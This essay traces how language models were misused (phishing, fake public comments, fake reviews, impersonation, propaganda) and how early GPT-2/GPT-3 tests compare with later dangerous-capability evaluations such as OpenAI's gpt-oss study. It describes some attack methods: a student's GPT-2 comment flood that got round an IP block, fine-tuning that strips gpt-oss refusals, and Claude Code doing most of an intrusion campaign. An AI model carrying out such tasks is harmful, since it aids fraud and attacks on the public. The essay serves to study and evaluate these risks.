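Spam was among the first misuses of GPT-3. With GPT-2, OpenAI's monitors had seen people only discuss it. OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) reported that the company had stopped hundreds of actors from misusing GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes than disinformation, including spam for dubious medical products and role-playing racist fantasies. OpenAI had designed its early safeguards mainly around political content and malicious code. It had limited the length of texts because past propagandists had written long articles, but it found that the limits had little effect on rule-breaking and came to think that short posts could be the greater risk. OpenAI did not break down the hundreds of cases, so the share that involved spam is unknown.

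The use of language models for phishing, which means tricking people into clicking harmful links or giving up passwords, was still experimental in 2021. A team at Singapore's Government Technology Agency sent 200 colleagues test emails, some written by people and some by GPT-3 working with a tool that assessed personality. More people clicked the links in the AI-written emails. In July 2023, the security firm SlashNext described WormGPT, which a seller was advertising on a hacking forum for writing fraudulent business emails. Its developer had reportedly built it on GPT-J, a free model with six billion parameters that the group EleutherAI had released in 2021.

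In February 2024 Microsoft and OpenAI announced that they had blocked five state-linked hacking groups, some of which had used OpenAI's models to draft phishing messages. OpenAI judged that the models gave the groups only limited, incremental help. In January 2025 Google found that government-backed groups worked faster with its Gemini models but had gained no new abilities.

The messages themselves are effective, however. In a 2024 experiment by Fredrik Heiding and colleagues, 54 per cent of recipients clicked on the link in a personalised email written entirely by AI. Emails written by human experts did equally well, while ordinary spam got 12 per cent. Each group had only about 25 people, so the gap between the AI emails and ordinary spam is convincing, but the tie with the experts is less so. If the tie is real, fraudsters can get an expert's results at much lower cost, which is roughly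 the advantage propagandists could get from GPT-3.

Online fraud has become one of the most common types of case in the company reports. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, published in February 2026, divides a typical scam into making contact, stirring up the victim's emotions and extracting money, with scammers using ChatGPT to write messages along the way. One gang looked for American men in their forties who worked in medicine and replied to their posts about golf.

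The most serious published case was a kind of misuse that OpenAI's 2019 list did not include. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, to attack about 30 organisations and had broken into a few. Anthropic estimated that the model did 80 to 90 per cent of the work.

### Public comments and fake reviews

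American agencies must invite public comment on new rules and consider the responses. Harvard Gazette's *Why an undergrad flooded government websites with bot comments* (2020) reports that Max Weiss, a Harvard student, had learned how much campaign groups valued these comments and wanted agencies to know how easily someone could fake them. He chose a consultation on Idaho's plan to change Medicaid, the public health insurance programme for people on low incomes.

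Weiss describes in *Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites* how he downloaded 18,896 comments on similar plans in 17 other states, changed the place names to Idaho's and fine-tuned the smallest GPT-2 on them. The model wrote 179,034 different comments. He read 2,082 of them and kept 1,001. A program submitted these at random intervals between 26 and 30 October 2019. The website blocked his computer's address after 897 comments, so the program sent the remaining 104 through addresses in Seattle and Frankfurt. His comments made up 55.3 per cent of the 1,810 that the agency received. He told the agency on the first working day after the consultation closed, and it withdrew all his comments.

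Weiss also tested whether people could recognise his generated comments. Of the 198 people who took his survey, 108 first showed that they could spot obviously machine-written comments. They then classified a mixture of real and generated comments and were right 49.63 per cent of the time. They judged 69 per cent of the generated comments and 67 per cent of the real ones to be human. They spent an average of 13.5 seconds on each comment, and an official who read more slowly might do better.

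The experiment cost less than $100. About half of the drafts he read were usable. If those were typical, he had about 86,000 usable comments, 47 times as many as the whole consultation attracted. Simple programs could already produce fake comments in such volume. The ones Zelikman had pointed to, which made up most of the 22 million comments that the telecommunications regulator received in 2017, came from programs that swapped synonyms. Their shared phrasing had given them away, and GPT-2's comments lacked it.

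Since then, published cases of machine-written comments have mainly involved social networks. The June 2025 edition of OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* includes bulk commenting among its ten cases, and the company's October 2026 report describes an Iranian operation that also posted comments in bulk.

Fake reviews became a business at about the time GPT-3 became easy to access. In September 2024 the US Federal Trade Commission accused Rytr, which had sold an AI writing assistant since April 2021, of offering a tool that produced detailed customer reviews from almost no input. Some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The commission later dropped its order against the company. In December 2024 the Transparency Company, which looks for fake reviews, said it had examined 73 million reviews of home, legal and medical services and was highly confident that AI had at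 least partly written 2.3 million of them, or about 3 per cent. This count may overstate the number of fakes, because the firm has an interest in finding them and real customers may use a model to tidy up their own opinions. The firm's finding that such reviews began to appear in large numbers in mid-2023 is more informative.

### Impersonation

OpenAI reported no case of impersonation with GPT-2 in 2019, but later reports contain many. Insurance Journal's *From Dating Scams to Fake Lawyers* (2026) summarises cases from OpenAI's February 2026 report in which people posed as law firms, a dating agency and US officials. One group, probably in China, invited American state officials and policy analysts to paid consultations and also sought advice on face-swapping software. The Iranian operation placed almost 100 articles in real publications under the names of invented journalists.

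Text is only part of such deceptions, and often the easier part. In 2025 someone used AI to imitate the voice and writing style of Marco Rubio, the US Secretary of State, and contacted at least three foreign ministers. Without using AI, the Burke Institute took a photograph of an Australian professor of food science, presented the professor as an expert on migration, and put the professor's name on an article copied from a real research institute. OpenAI checked 36 articles on the Burke Institute's site and found that 34 were copies.

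### Extremist propaganda

McGuffie and Newhouse had expected extremists to adopt language models quickly. In *Algorithms and Terrorism* (2021), two United Nations bodies found no clear evidence that terrorist groups were using AI.

In 2022 the YouTuber Yannic Kilcher produced the closest real case to the forum Middlebury had imagined. He fine-tuned GPT-J on several years of posts from the politics board of 4chan, an anonymous forum known for racism, and had bots post the results there, about 15,000 times in one day. Some users noticed an account that posted at all hours, apparently from the Seychelles, and argued over whether it was a bot. Kilcher presented the episode partly as a prank, and the forum's users had not agreed to take part. The episode shows that one programmer could fill an extremist forum with text that fit in, but nobody measured whether the posts affected anyone, and the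 board was already full of similar posts.

Terrorist and extremist groups began experimenting with generative AI after ChatGPT appeared. In November 2023 Tech Against Terrorism, which the United Nations helped set up, reported that it had archived more than 5,000 pieces of AI-generated content from terrorist and extremist channels. It thought the groups were still at an early stage of using the technology. In 2024 supporters of Islamic State published news bulletins with AI-generated presenters. These findings agree with Baele's description of sporadic use. Some violent people have sought information from a model rather than propaganda. According to American investigators, the man who bombed a fertility clinic in Palm Springs, California, in May 2025 had asked an AI chat program about explosives.

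### Why the early years were quiet

There are four possible explanations, and more than one can be true. People may have exaggerated the danger, the staged release may have helped prevent misuse, misuse may have been impractical until tools became easier to use, or it may have happened unnoticed.

The argument that the warnings were exaggerated rests on how little the campaigns achieved, even with much better models. Nimmo and a colleague wrote in October 2024, as quoted by CyberScoop, that they had seen no meaningful breakthroughs in building viral audiences. *The fundamental rights risks of countering cognitive warfare with artificial intelligence* cites research finding that most exposure to such content reinforces what voters already believe, although it calls the overall evidence inconclusive. But OpenAI's 2019 warning was largely about cost, which did fall. The people who issued warnings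 were roughly right about what others would do with language models, but they overestimated GPT-2 itself and the effect on public opinion.

The delay in releasing the full GPT-2 probably prevented little misuse directly. The Brown students' replica ended it after six months. If the delay had been holding misuse back, cases should have appeared in 2020, but none are known. Weiss needed only the smallest version, which had been public since the first day. OpenAI's control over GPT-3 may have mattered more, because the company could close accounts and closed hundreds. Even so, Porr in effect used a friend of a friend's account, and the Reddit bot used someone else's app. The delay may still have done some good by giving researchers time to build detectors and study the model, a benefit that counting misuse cases would not measure.

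Solaiman and colleagues predicted in 2019 that easy interfaces would bring in unskilled people, and the dates fit that prediction well. OpenAI dropped its waiting list for GPT-3 in late 2021 and released ChatGPT a year later. WormGPT, the wave of machine-written reviews and DC Weekly's conversion all followed in 2023. GPT-J had been free since 2021 but turned up in a criminal product only two years later. DC Weekly is especially informative, because Solaiman and colleagues thought that users of its kind, such as Russian operations, were the most able to exploit GPT-2, yet it was still copying and pasting four years later. However, models also became much better at following instructions over this period, and companies only began publishing cases of misuse in 2024. Convenience, quality and scrutiny all increased together, so the dates are not enough to separate their effects.

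Some misuse surely went undetected. Readers could not reliably recognise GPT-2's better texts, and OpenAI acknowledged in November 2019 that it could not be aware of all threats. DC Weekly was caught partly because careless editing left notes in its published text, which a more careful operator would have removed. Companies cannot see what people do with models they download and run themselves, and customers can move between services. The October 2025 edition of OpenAI's report mentions an actor whom both OpenAI and Anthropic had caught.

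The number of GPT-2 campaigns that could have gone undetected depends on the chance of catching each one. If investigators had a one in five chance of exposing a campaign and recognising its text as machine-written, they would have had a 51 per cent chance of missing every campaign if there were three, and about a 1 per cent chance if there were 20. The lack of known cases is therefore evidence against widespread use, but hardly any evidence against use by a few careful people. It would be weaker evidence if the chance of detection were lower, and nobody knows the true chance.

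Comparing GPT-2's staged release with an immediate full release would settle part of the dispute, but the immediate release never happened. The closest available comparison is CTRL, a slightly larger model that Salesforce published in full in September 2019. No wave of misuse followed, but the Brown replica and three versions of GPT-2 were already public by then, so CTRL gave propagandists little that was new. OpenAI's warning also changed the risk of misuse by attracting both amateurs and the researchers who built detectors. Nobody was counting machine-written spam or propaganda before February 2019, and later counts depend on how hard companies looked and what they chose to publish.

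## What the cases share, and why they did not test for catastrophic capabilities

The researchers who studied GPT-2 and GPT-3 predicted fairly well what people would later do with language models. They tested for fake news, extremist propaganda and disinformation. None of them tested whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, and OpenAI examined cyberattacks only once, briefly, in 2021. The red teams at Microsoft and MITRE examined neither risk.

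In the tables below, Millennium Challenge represents the military and intelligence red teams, because Team B argued about evidence without testing anything. Multics represents the attacks on computer systems, because many records of Eligible Receiver 97 remain secret.

| Case | Who tested what | Feared harm | Compared with | Decision that followed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge, 2002 | U.S. Joint Forces Command tried new war-fighting concepts on a thinking enemy | Defeat by a weaker opponent | Nothing | The command put forward two of four concepts |
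| Multics, 1972–73 | Two Air Force officers tried to break into a shared computer | Theft of military secrets | Rival systems, informally | Repairs, and no uncleared users |
| Machine-learning red teams, to 2020 | Microsoft, MITRE and others attacked working models | Fooled, stolen or disabled models | Nothing | A public catalogue of attacks |
| GPT-2 release, 2019 | OpenAI watched for misuse and collected partners' findings | Fake news, spam, impersonation | The next smaller version | Full release in November |
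| Cornell, 2019 | Readers rated news stories by GPT-2 | Belief in false news | Real articles and smaller versions | OpenAI cited the scores when it released the model |
| Middlebury, 2019–20 | Terrorism researchers had GPT-2 and GPT-3 write propaganda | Radicalisation | Ordinary GPT-2, by vocabulary | OpenAI weighed the GPT-2 findings |
| Detectors, 2019 | Several laboratories tried to recognise machine-written text | Propaganda that passes as human | Guessing, other detectors, human readers | Release of Grover, and a caution about GPT-2 |
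| Georgetown, 2021 | Researchers gave GPT-3 six disinformation tasks | A repeat of the 2016 election interference | No human-written propaganda | None, though it advised websites |

The next table shows which of the six features of a full dangerous capability evaluation each case had. One feature, a comparison with people who lack the model, does not apply to the first three cases, which examined a battle plan, an operating system and the defences of machine-learning products.

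| Case | Severe harm named | With and without the model | Serious elicitation | Threshold set beforehand | Repeatable | Decision depended on it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Millennium Challenge | Yes | n/a | Partly | No | No | Partly |
| Multics | Yes | n/a | Partly | Partly | Yes | Yes |
| Machine-learning red teams | No | n/a | Partly | No | Yes | No |
| GPT-2 release | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Partly | Yes |
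| Cornell | Partly | Partly | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Middlebury | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | Partly |
| Detectors | Partly | No | Partly | No | Yes | Partly |
| Georgetown | Partly | No | Partly | No | Partly | No |

Some of these marks are debatable, but those in the threshold column are hard to dispute. The testers in the eight cases never said beforehand which result would stop a plan, a purchase or a release. Multics is marked "partly" because Honeywell had called its system secure enough, and a single break-in refuted that. A claim that a language model is safe to publish has no such clear point of refutation, so someone has to choose a threshold.

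All eight sets of testers imitated an adversary, at least in part, but all stopped short of what a determined one would do. For example, Karger and Schell attacked Multics in their spare hours, and the Cornell researchers never fine-tuned GPT-2. The security testers were better at producing findings that others could check. The misuse researchers studied harm to the public, which the security testers mostly ignored, but that harm was slow and diffuse. The misuse studies are marked "partly" in the first column because persuasion is on the list of dangerous capabilities that Shevlane and colleagues later drew up.

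### Weak models

The simplest explanation for the missing tests is that the models were too weak to need them. GPT-2 wrote a reasonable passage about half the time on subjects common in its training data, and GPT-3's longer texts lost focus after a few paragraphs. A test of whether GPT-2 could help with a biological weapon would almost certainly have shown that it could not.

A negative result would still have been useful. Shevlane and colleagues advise developers to test weaker models before a large training run, because they can give early warning of what the larger model will do. GPT-3 had more than a hundred times as many parameters as GPT-2 and arrived a year later. Asking both models the same hundred virology questions would have taken little effort and provided the first two data points for a trend.

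Some people at OpenAI also saw the weakness of GPT-2 as a reason to start early. One employee, whom Shevlane interviewed under the pseudonym Cameron, wanted to change publication norms at a time "when it will seem like a big joke" so that they would be in place when they mattered. Fortune (2025) reports that OpenAI gave a similar account that year, writing that it had once expected human-level AI to arrive in a sudden jump and had therefore treated GPT-2 with "outsized caution" as practice. Miles Brundage, who had been closely involved in the release, accused the company of rewriting history. Cameron's remark gives OpenAI's version some support, although the company's 2019 documents clearly show that it was also worried about spam at the time. Either way, OpenAI practiced withholding a model but did not practice finding out what a model could do.

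Some AI researchers were already worried about catastrophe. Shevlane and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which 36 per cent of AI researchers thought AI systems could plausibly cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war, but a year later very few tests covered harm on that scale.

### The election of 2016

Russian interference in the 2016 American election gave people a ready example of how a text-writing machine might be used. *The Coming Automation of Propaganda* (Adkins and Hibbard, 2019), which warned about bots, opens with American policymakers' indecision over how to prevent a repeat. CSET called the Russian effort the most famous disinformation campaign of the century and tested GPT-3 on tasks common in many modern campaigns. By 2019, experts on disinformation were also easy to find, and they naturally studied disinformation.

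The people who wrote OpenAI's announcement knew about dangers other than propaganda. Three of them had co-written the 2018 report on malicious uses of AI, which treated propaganda as only one example. Shevlane offers a better explanation for their narrow focus than oversight, which he calls the identification problem. Holding a model back makes sense only if the laboratory can name an ability that is both risky and not already widely available. GPT-2 stood out for writing long, coherent text. A government could also have used it to sort through intercepted messages, but BERT, a Google language model that anyone could download, did such work about as well, so keeping GPT-2 private would not have protected anyone from that use.

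The election therefore probably influenced which kinds of text people worried about, and its influence is clear in Georgetown's six tasks. The election does less to explain why they worried about text at all.

### Red teams that tested defences

Much of the security red teams' procedure suits dangerous capability evaluation, but they used it to find out whether an outsider could get into a system or make it fail. The review that Sinha and colleagues draw on found that computer-security and AI red teaming had largely separate researchers and conferences. Majumdar and colleagues write that few people in AI had heard of red teaming when ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, unless they had worked in the military or in security.

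But the researchers studying language-model misuse knew methods from computer security. Solaiman and colleagues sorted GPT-2's possible misusers by skill and resources and took the term "advanced persistent threat" from that field. The Grover paper borrowed threat modelling from it, and in April 2020 a group that included OpenAI staff recommended red teams for AI developers. Misuse researchers could have applied these methods to any harm they chose. The separation between security and misuse research explains why Microsoft's and MITRE's teams did not examine what models enable people to do, but it cannot explain the choices made at OpenAI or Georgetown.

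### Whether to publish

OpenAI studied GPT-2 to decide whether to put it online, and that purpose shaped the questions it asked. Shevlane reports that in January 2019 Google researchers published a post on a related design and listed writing realistic long articles among its exciting uses. Cameron and others at OpenAI read the post and concluded that rivals would soon release something similar in the usual way, so OpenAI should speak first and frame the debate. From then on, much depended on what other laboratories might publish.

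Shevlane and colleagues want a worrying result from a dangerous capability evaluation to be able to delay a training run, lead a developer to build a smaller model, or prompt tighter security around the parameters. OpenAI was not making any of these decisions about GPT-2, and it had already trained all four versions when it announced them.

Solaiman and colleagues found it difficult to weigh harms against benefits before publication and saw an "urgent need" for principled ways of making such decisions. They concluded that the evidence gave them confidence to release the largest model, but they did not say what would have removed that confidence.

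A developer deciding whether to publish a model can still set a danger threshold, as OpenAI did for its gpt-oss models in 2025. With GPT-3, OpenAI kept the parameters and could close any customer's account, so it could test and adjust at leisure. It still set no threshold, and that also needs explaining.

### Four agreements and no evaluator

In 2019, no organisation was responsible for testing each new language model. OpenAI negotiated separately with four institutions. Each studied a subject it already knew, and none of their projects required expertise in virology.

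Access to Grover was looser. Rowan Zellers, who led the project, told Shevlane that when a researcher emailed to ask for the largest version, he looked up the name on Google. He said a university address probably helped. This informal vetting got the model to researchers quickly, but it could not produce a fixed series of tests. Even Middlebury, which studied both GPT-2 and GPT-3, changed its methods in between, so its two sets of results cannot be compared.

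However, a developer can start testing without an outside evaluator. Shevlane and colleagues write that nothing can replace a company's own tests, because its staff know the model best and have the fullest access to it. OpenAI, for example, tested its code-writing model for cyber misuse itself. The lack of a standing evaluator may also result from a lack of interest in such tests, since evaluators can't make a living from them unless someone wants the results.

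### Poor elicitation and the "Trend 3" passage

Testers in these years were not good at bringing out a model's best performance. CSET called its own findings a low-end estimate, and for many months after GPT-3's release nobody showed how much better it reasoned when it wrote out its steps. A test for dangerous knowledge in 2020 might well have missed some of what a model knew.

This would have made a reassuring score less trustworthy, but it was not a reason to skip testing. Researchers could also fine-tune models themselves, as Middlebury's team and the student Max Weiss had both done with GPT-2 by the end of 2019.

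Solaiman and colleagues came close to the modern approach near the end of their 2019 report for OpenAI, which was about to release the full GPT-2 model. Under "More risk analysis", one of the trends to watch in language models, they said it was unclear how to compare two models' potential for misuse, especially with fine-tuning. Grover wrote believable news more reliably than GPT-2, for example, but GPT-2's broader training might make it easier to misuse in other ways. A key consideration, they wrote, was the time and expertise needed to produce text of a given quality "with the aid of a model versus without it". This difference is now called uplift.

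Neither OpenAI nor its partners measured how much time or skill the model would save an attacker. Cornell researchers measured how credible the stories were but did not time anyone. Karger and Schell had done part of this work in 1974, when they recorded that their attacks on Multics took about 257 hours and estimated how much training an attacker would need.

The experiment would have been affordable. Suppose, using invented figures, that 100 people each write a false news story, half of them with GPT-2, and readers score the stories without knowing which were written with the model. The writers take 60 minutes on average without the model and 45 with it, and individual times vary by about 30 minutes either way. With 50 people in each group, the margin of error on the difference is about 12 minutes, so a saving of 15 minutes would be just large enough to distinguish from chance. At $15 an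 hour, the writing would cost about $1,300. Cornell researchers had already paid more than 3,000 people to read for their surveys.

The passage said that the answer would change as tools improved. That is a reason to repeat the measurement with each model, but it may also have made a single measurement seem hardly worth doing. The idea also covered only text. If OpenAI had asked the same question about laboratory work or breaking into computers, it would have had the outline of a dangerous capability evaluation.

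### Codex, the borderline case

Two years later, OpenAI did consider whether a model could help someone break into computers. The model was Codex, a version of GPT trained further on public code from GitHub so that it could write programs from a description. OpenAI's *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (2021) includes an appendix on what a criminal could do with it.

When the testers asked Codex for malicious code, it struggled to write injection attacks, which trick a database or an operating system into running an attacker's commands. It easily wrote a program to encrypt every file in a folder, which is one component of ransomware but also of harmless backup software. When asked to find security flaws in code, it did no better than rudimentary programs that scan for known kinds of mistake. It had no advantage over ordinary language models in writing phishing messages.

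"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" also examined a danger to Codex's users. Criminals publish malicious software packages whose names differ by a letter or two from those of popular ones. Codex rarely suggested such a package unprompted, but it would complete the misspelt name if a programmer had begun to type it.

OpenAI concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development", because it was no more efficient or effective than conventional tools. The company noted one possible exception, malware that keeps rewriting itself to escape detection, since Codex produces a different program each time. OpenAI also thought it unlikely that such a model could build parts of complex, safety-critical systems with offensive uses.

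This is a real uplift argument, since OpenAI named attackers, compared the model with what they already had, and reached a conclusion about the difference. But it lacks numbers, and the misuse analysis does not include how many attempts the testers made, how skilled they were, any mention of trying to train Codex further on attack code, or a definition of "materially." OpenAI was exact elsewhere in the paper. To test whether Codex wrote insecure code by accident, it counted encryption keys shorter than 2,048 bits as failures, and to study the effect of buggy examples, it ran the model on 158 programming problems. It set no comparable threshold for how much Codex could help attackers.

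OpenAI proposed to manage the remaining risk by monitoring customers and limiting how fast they could use the service. A year later, *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models* (Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues, 2022) set out a wider method for finding the technical, social, political and economic hazards of such models. It included a way to measure how complex an instruction a model could carry out compared with a person. This measures general ability, and a developer would still have to connect the result to a particular harm.

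Codex weakens several of the explanations above. OpenAI tested it for cyber misuse even though no outside evaluator took part and nobody had set a threshold, and the model failed most of the tests. The misuse studies suggest that people tested for the harm closest to what a model visibly did well. Fluent prose made them think of propaganda and working code made them think of malware, but neither made them think of biological misuse. This is an inference from what they tested, but it fits Shevlane's identification problem. It would also explain why so few people checked for abilities that nobody had yet noticed, which are the ones most likely to come as a surprise in a general-purpose model.

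### From GPT-2 to gpt-oss

On 5 August 2025 OpenAI released two language models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, whose parameters anyone could download. As with GPT-2, OpenAI could not withdraw the models once people had downloaded them. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes how the company tried, before the release, to make the larger model as dangerous as it could.

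| | GPT-2, 2019 | gpt-oss-120b, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Feared harm | Fake news, spam, impersonation | Biological weapons, major cyberattacks |
| Who fine-tuned it as an adversary would | Middlebury researchers, on a modest rented machine | OpenAI, with its most effective training methods |
| Compared with | The next smaller version, newspaper articles | Other open models, OpenAI's o3, human experts |
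| Outsiders | Four research partners | Three reviewers of the method, one of whom also tested the model |
| Threshold | None | A level called High, with unpublished criteria |
| Outcome | Release | Release |

Middlebury's work was a direct precedent for the fine-tuning, but on a smaller scale. Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with technical skill and at least a million dollars' worth of computing, who could retrain gpt-oss but not build such a model from scratch. They simulated this attacker using reinforcement learning, in which a computer scores a model's answers and adjusts its parameters to make high-scoring answers more likely. Rewarding the model for complying with dangerous requests reduced its refusals to nearly zero without damaging its other abilities.

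They then trained one copy for biology, teaching it to use a web browser and training it on laboratory instructions into which another model had inserted mistakes. They trained another copy for hacking on 264 "capture the flag" puzzles, in which players break into a system to find hidden text.

In biology the training helped considerably, partly because the model no longer refused. On questions about all stages of making a biological weapon, it scored higher than the experts. It did worse at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that on one such test every model scored below 42 per cent, the median score among 19 scientists with doctorates.

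The hacking copy hardly improved. Neither it nor any other model completed an attack on a simulated network without hints. It mostly failed through poor planning, such as giving up too early or wasting time on slow commands. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 attempts at each professional-level puzzle to solve three-quarters of them. An attacker searching published code for flaws could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden on a live network probably could not.

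Under OpenAI's framework, a model is High in biology if it gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. The company's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the retrained gpt-oss fell short of this level. The main evidence was that it generally scored below o3, an earlier OpenAI model that the company had also placed below High. But SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biological risks, found that the two scored about equally on its own tests. OpenAI had already treated ChatGPT Agent, launched the month before, as High.

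### Reviewers without a pass mark

The role of outsiders changed less than the tests did. OpenAI asked SecureBio, the researcher Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, to criticise its method. They made 22 recommendations, and OpenAI acted on 11. Of METR's 17 recommendations, METR (2025) counted eight as implemented and OpenAI counted nine, probably because METR gave only partial credit for one. Among other changes, OpenAI added training data on faulty laboratory procedures and reran a test whose earlier version had overstated the models' performance.

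METR worked under limits similar to those on the GPT-2 partners. It had signed a nondisclosure agreement and had to submit its account of the review to OpenAI for approval. It kept its conclusions but removed a comparison between the published paper and an earlier draft, because OpenAI considered drafts confidential. OpenAI accepted only recommendations that it could carry out within 14 business days and did not ask METR whether the release was a good idea.

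METR's main unresolved complaint was about the threshold for the High level. It asked for clear criteria, including which expert scores a model would have to beat. OpenAI replied that it judged the evidence as a whole, and later that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology, but it did not share those thresholds or explain how it had chosen them.

Whether a model passes can depend on which expert score it is compared with. On a test of practical know-how that experts rarely write down, every model beat 63 per cent, the score of a strong individual expert, but none beat 80 per cent, the score of the experts' most common answers taken together. A reader who does not know which score counts cannot tell whether the models passed. The procedures test mattered most, because o3 had beaten the experts on OpenAI's other three biology tests. An unpublished threshold restrains a company's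 own staff if they keep to it, which is more than OpenAI had in 2019, but outsiders cannot check whether they do.

OpenAI also did not measure uplift directly. It compared models with experts and with one another on written questions and puzzles, and inferred from the scores how much a novice would gain. It did not run the experiment implied by the "Trend 3" passage, in which one group of people uses the model and another works without it.

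OpenAI also argued, as it had in November 2019, that its new model added little to what was already public. When two strong Chinese models, Qwen 3 Thinking and Kimi K2, came out during its testing of gpt-oss, OpenAI added them to the comparison. On most biology tests, at least one open model now scored about as well as gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues had not retrained the rival models for harm, so they probably underestimated what those models could do, which makes the finding of a small difference more convincing.

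The argument has the same weakness it had with GPT-2, which is that every release raises the baseline for the next. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge this and warn that a series of open models, none of them a clear leap, could together reach the High level or beyond. They say developers should therefore also judge each model by its absolute capabilities.
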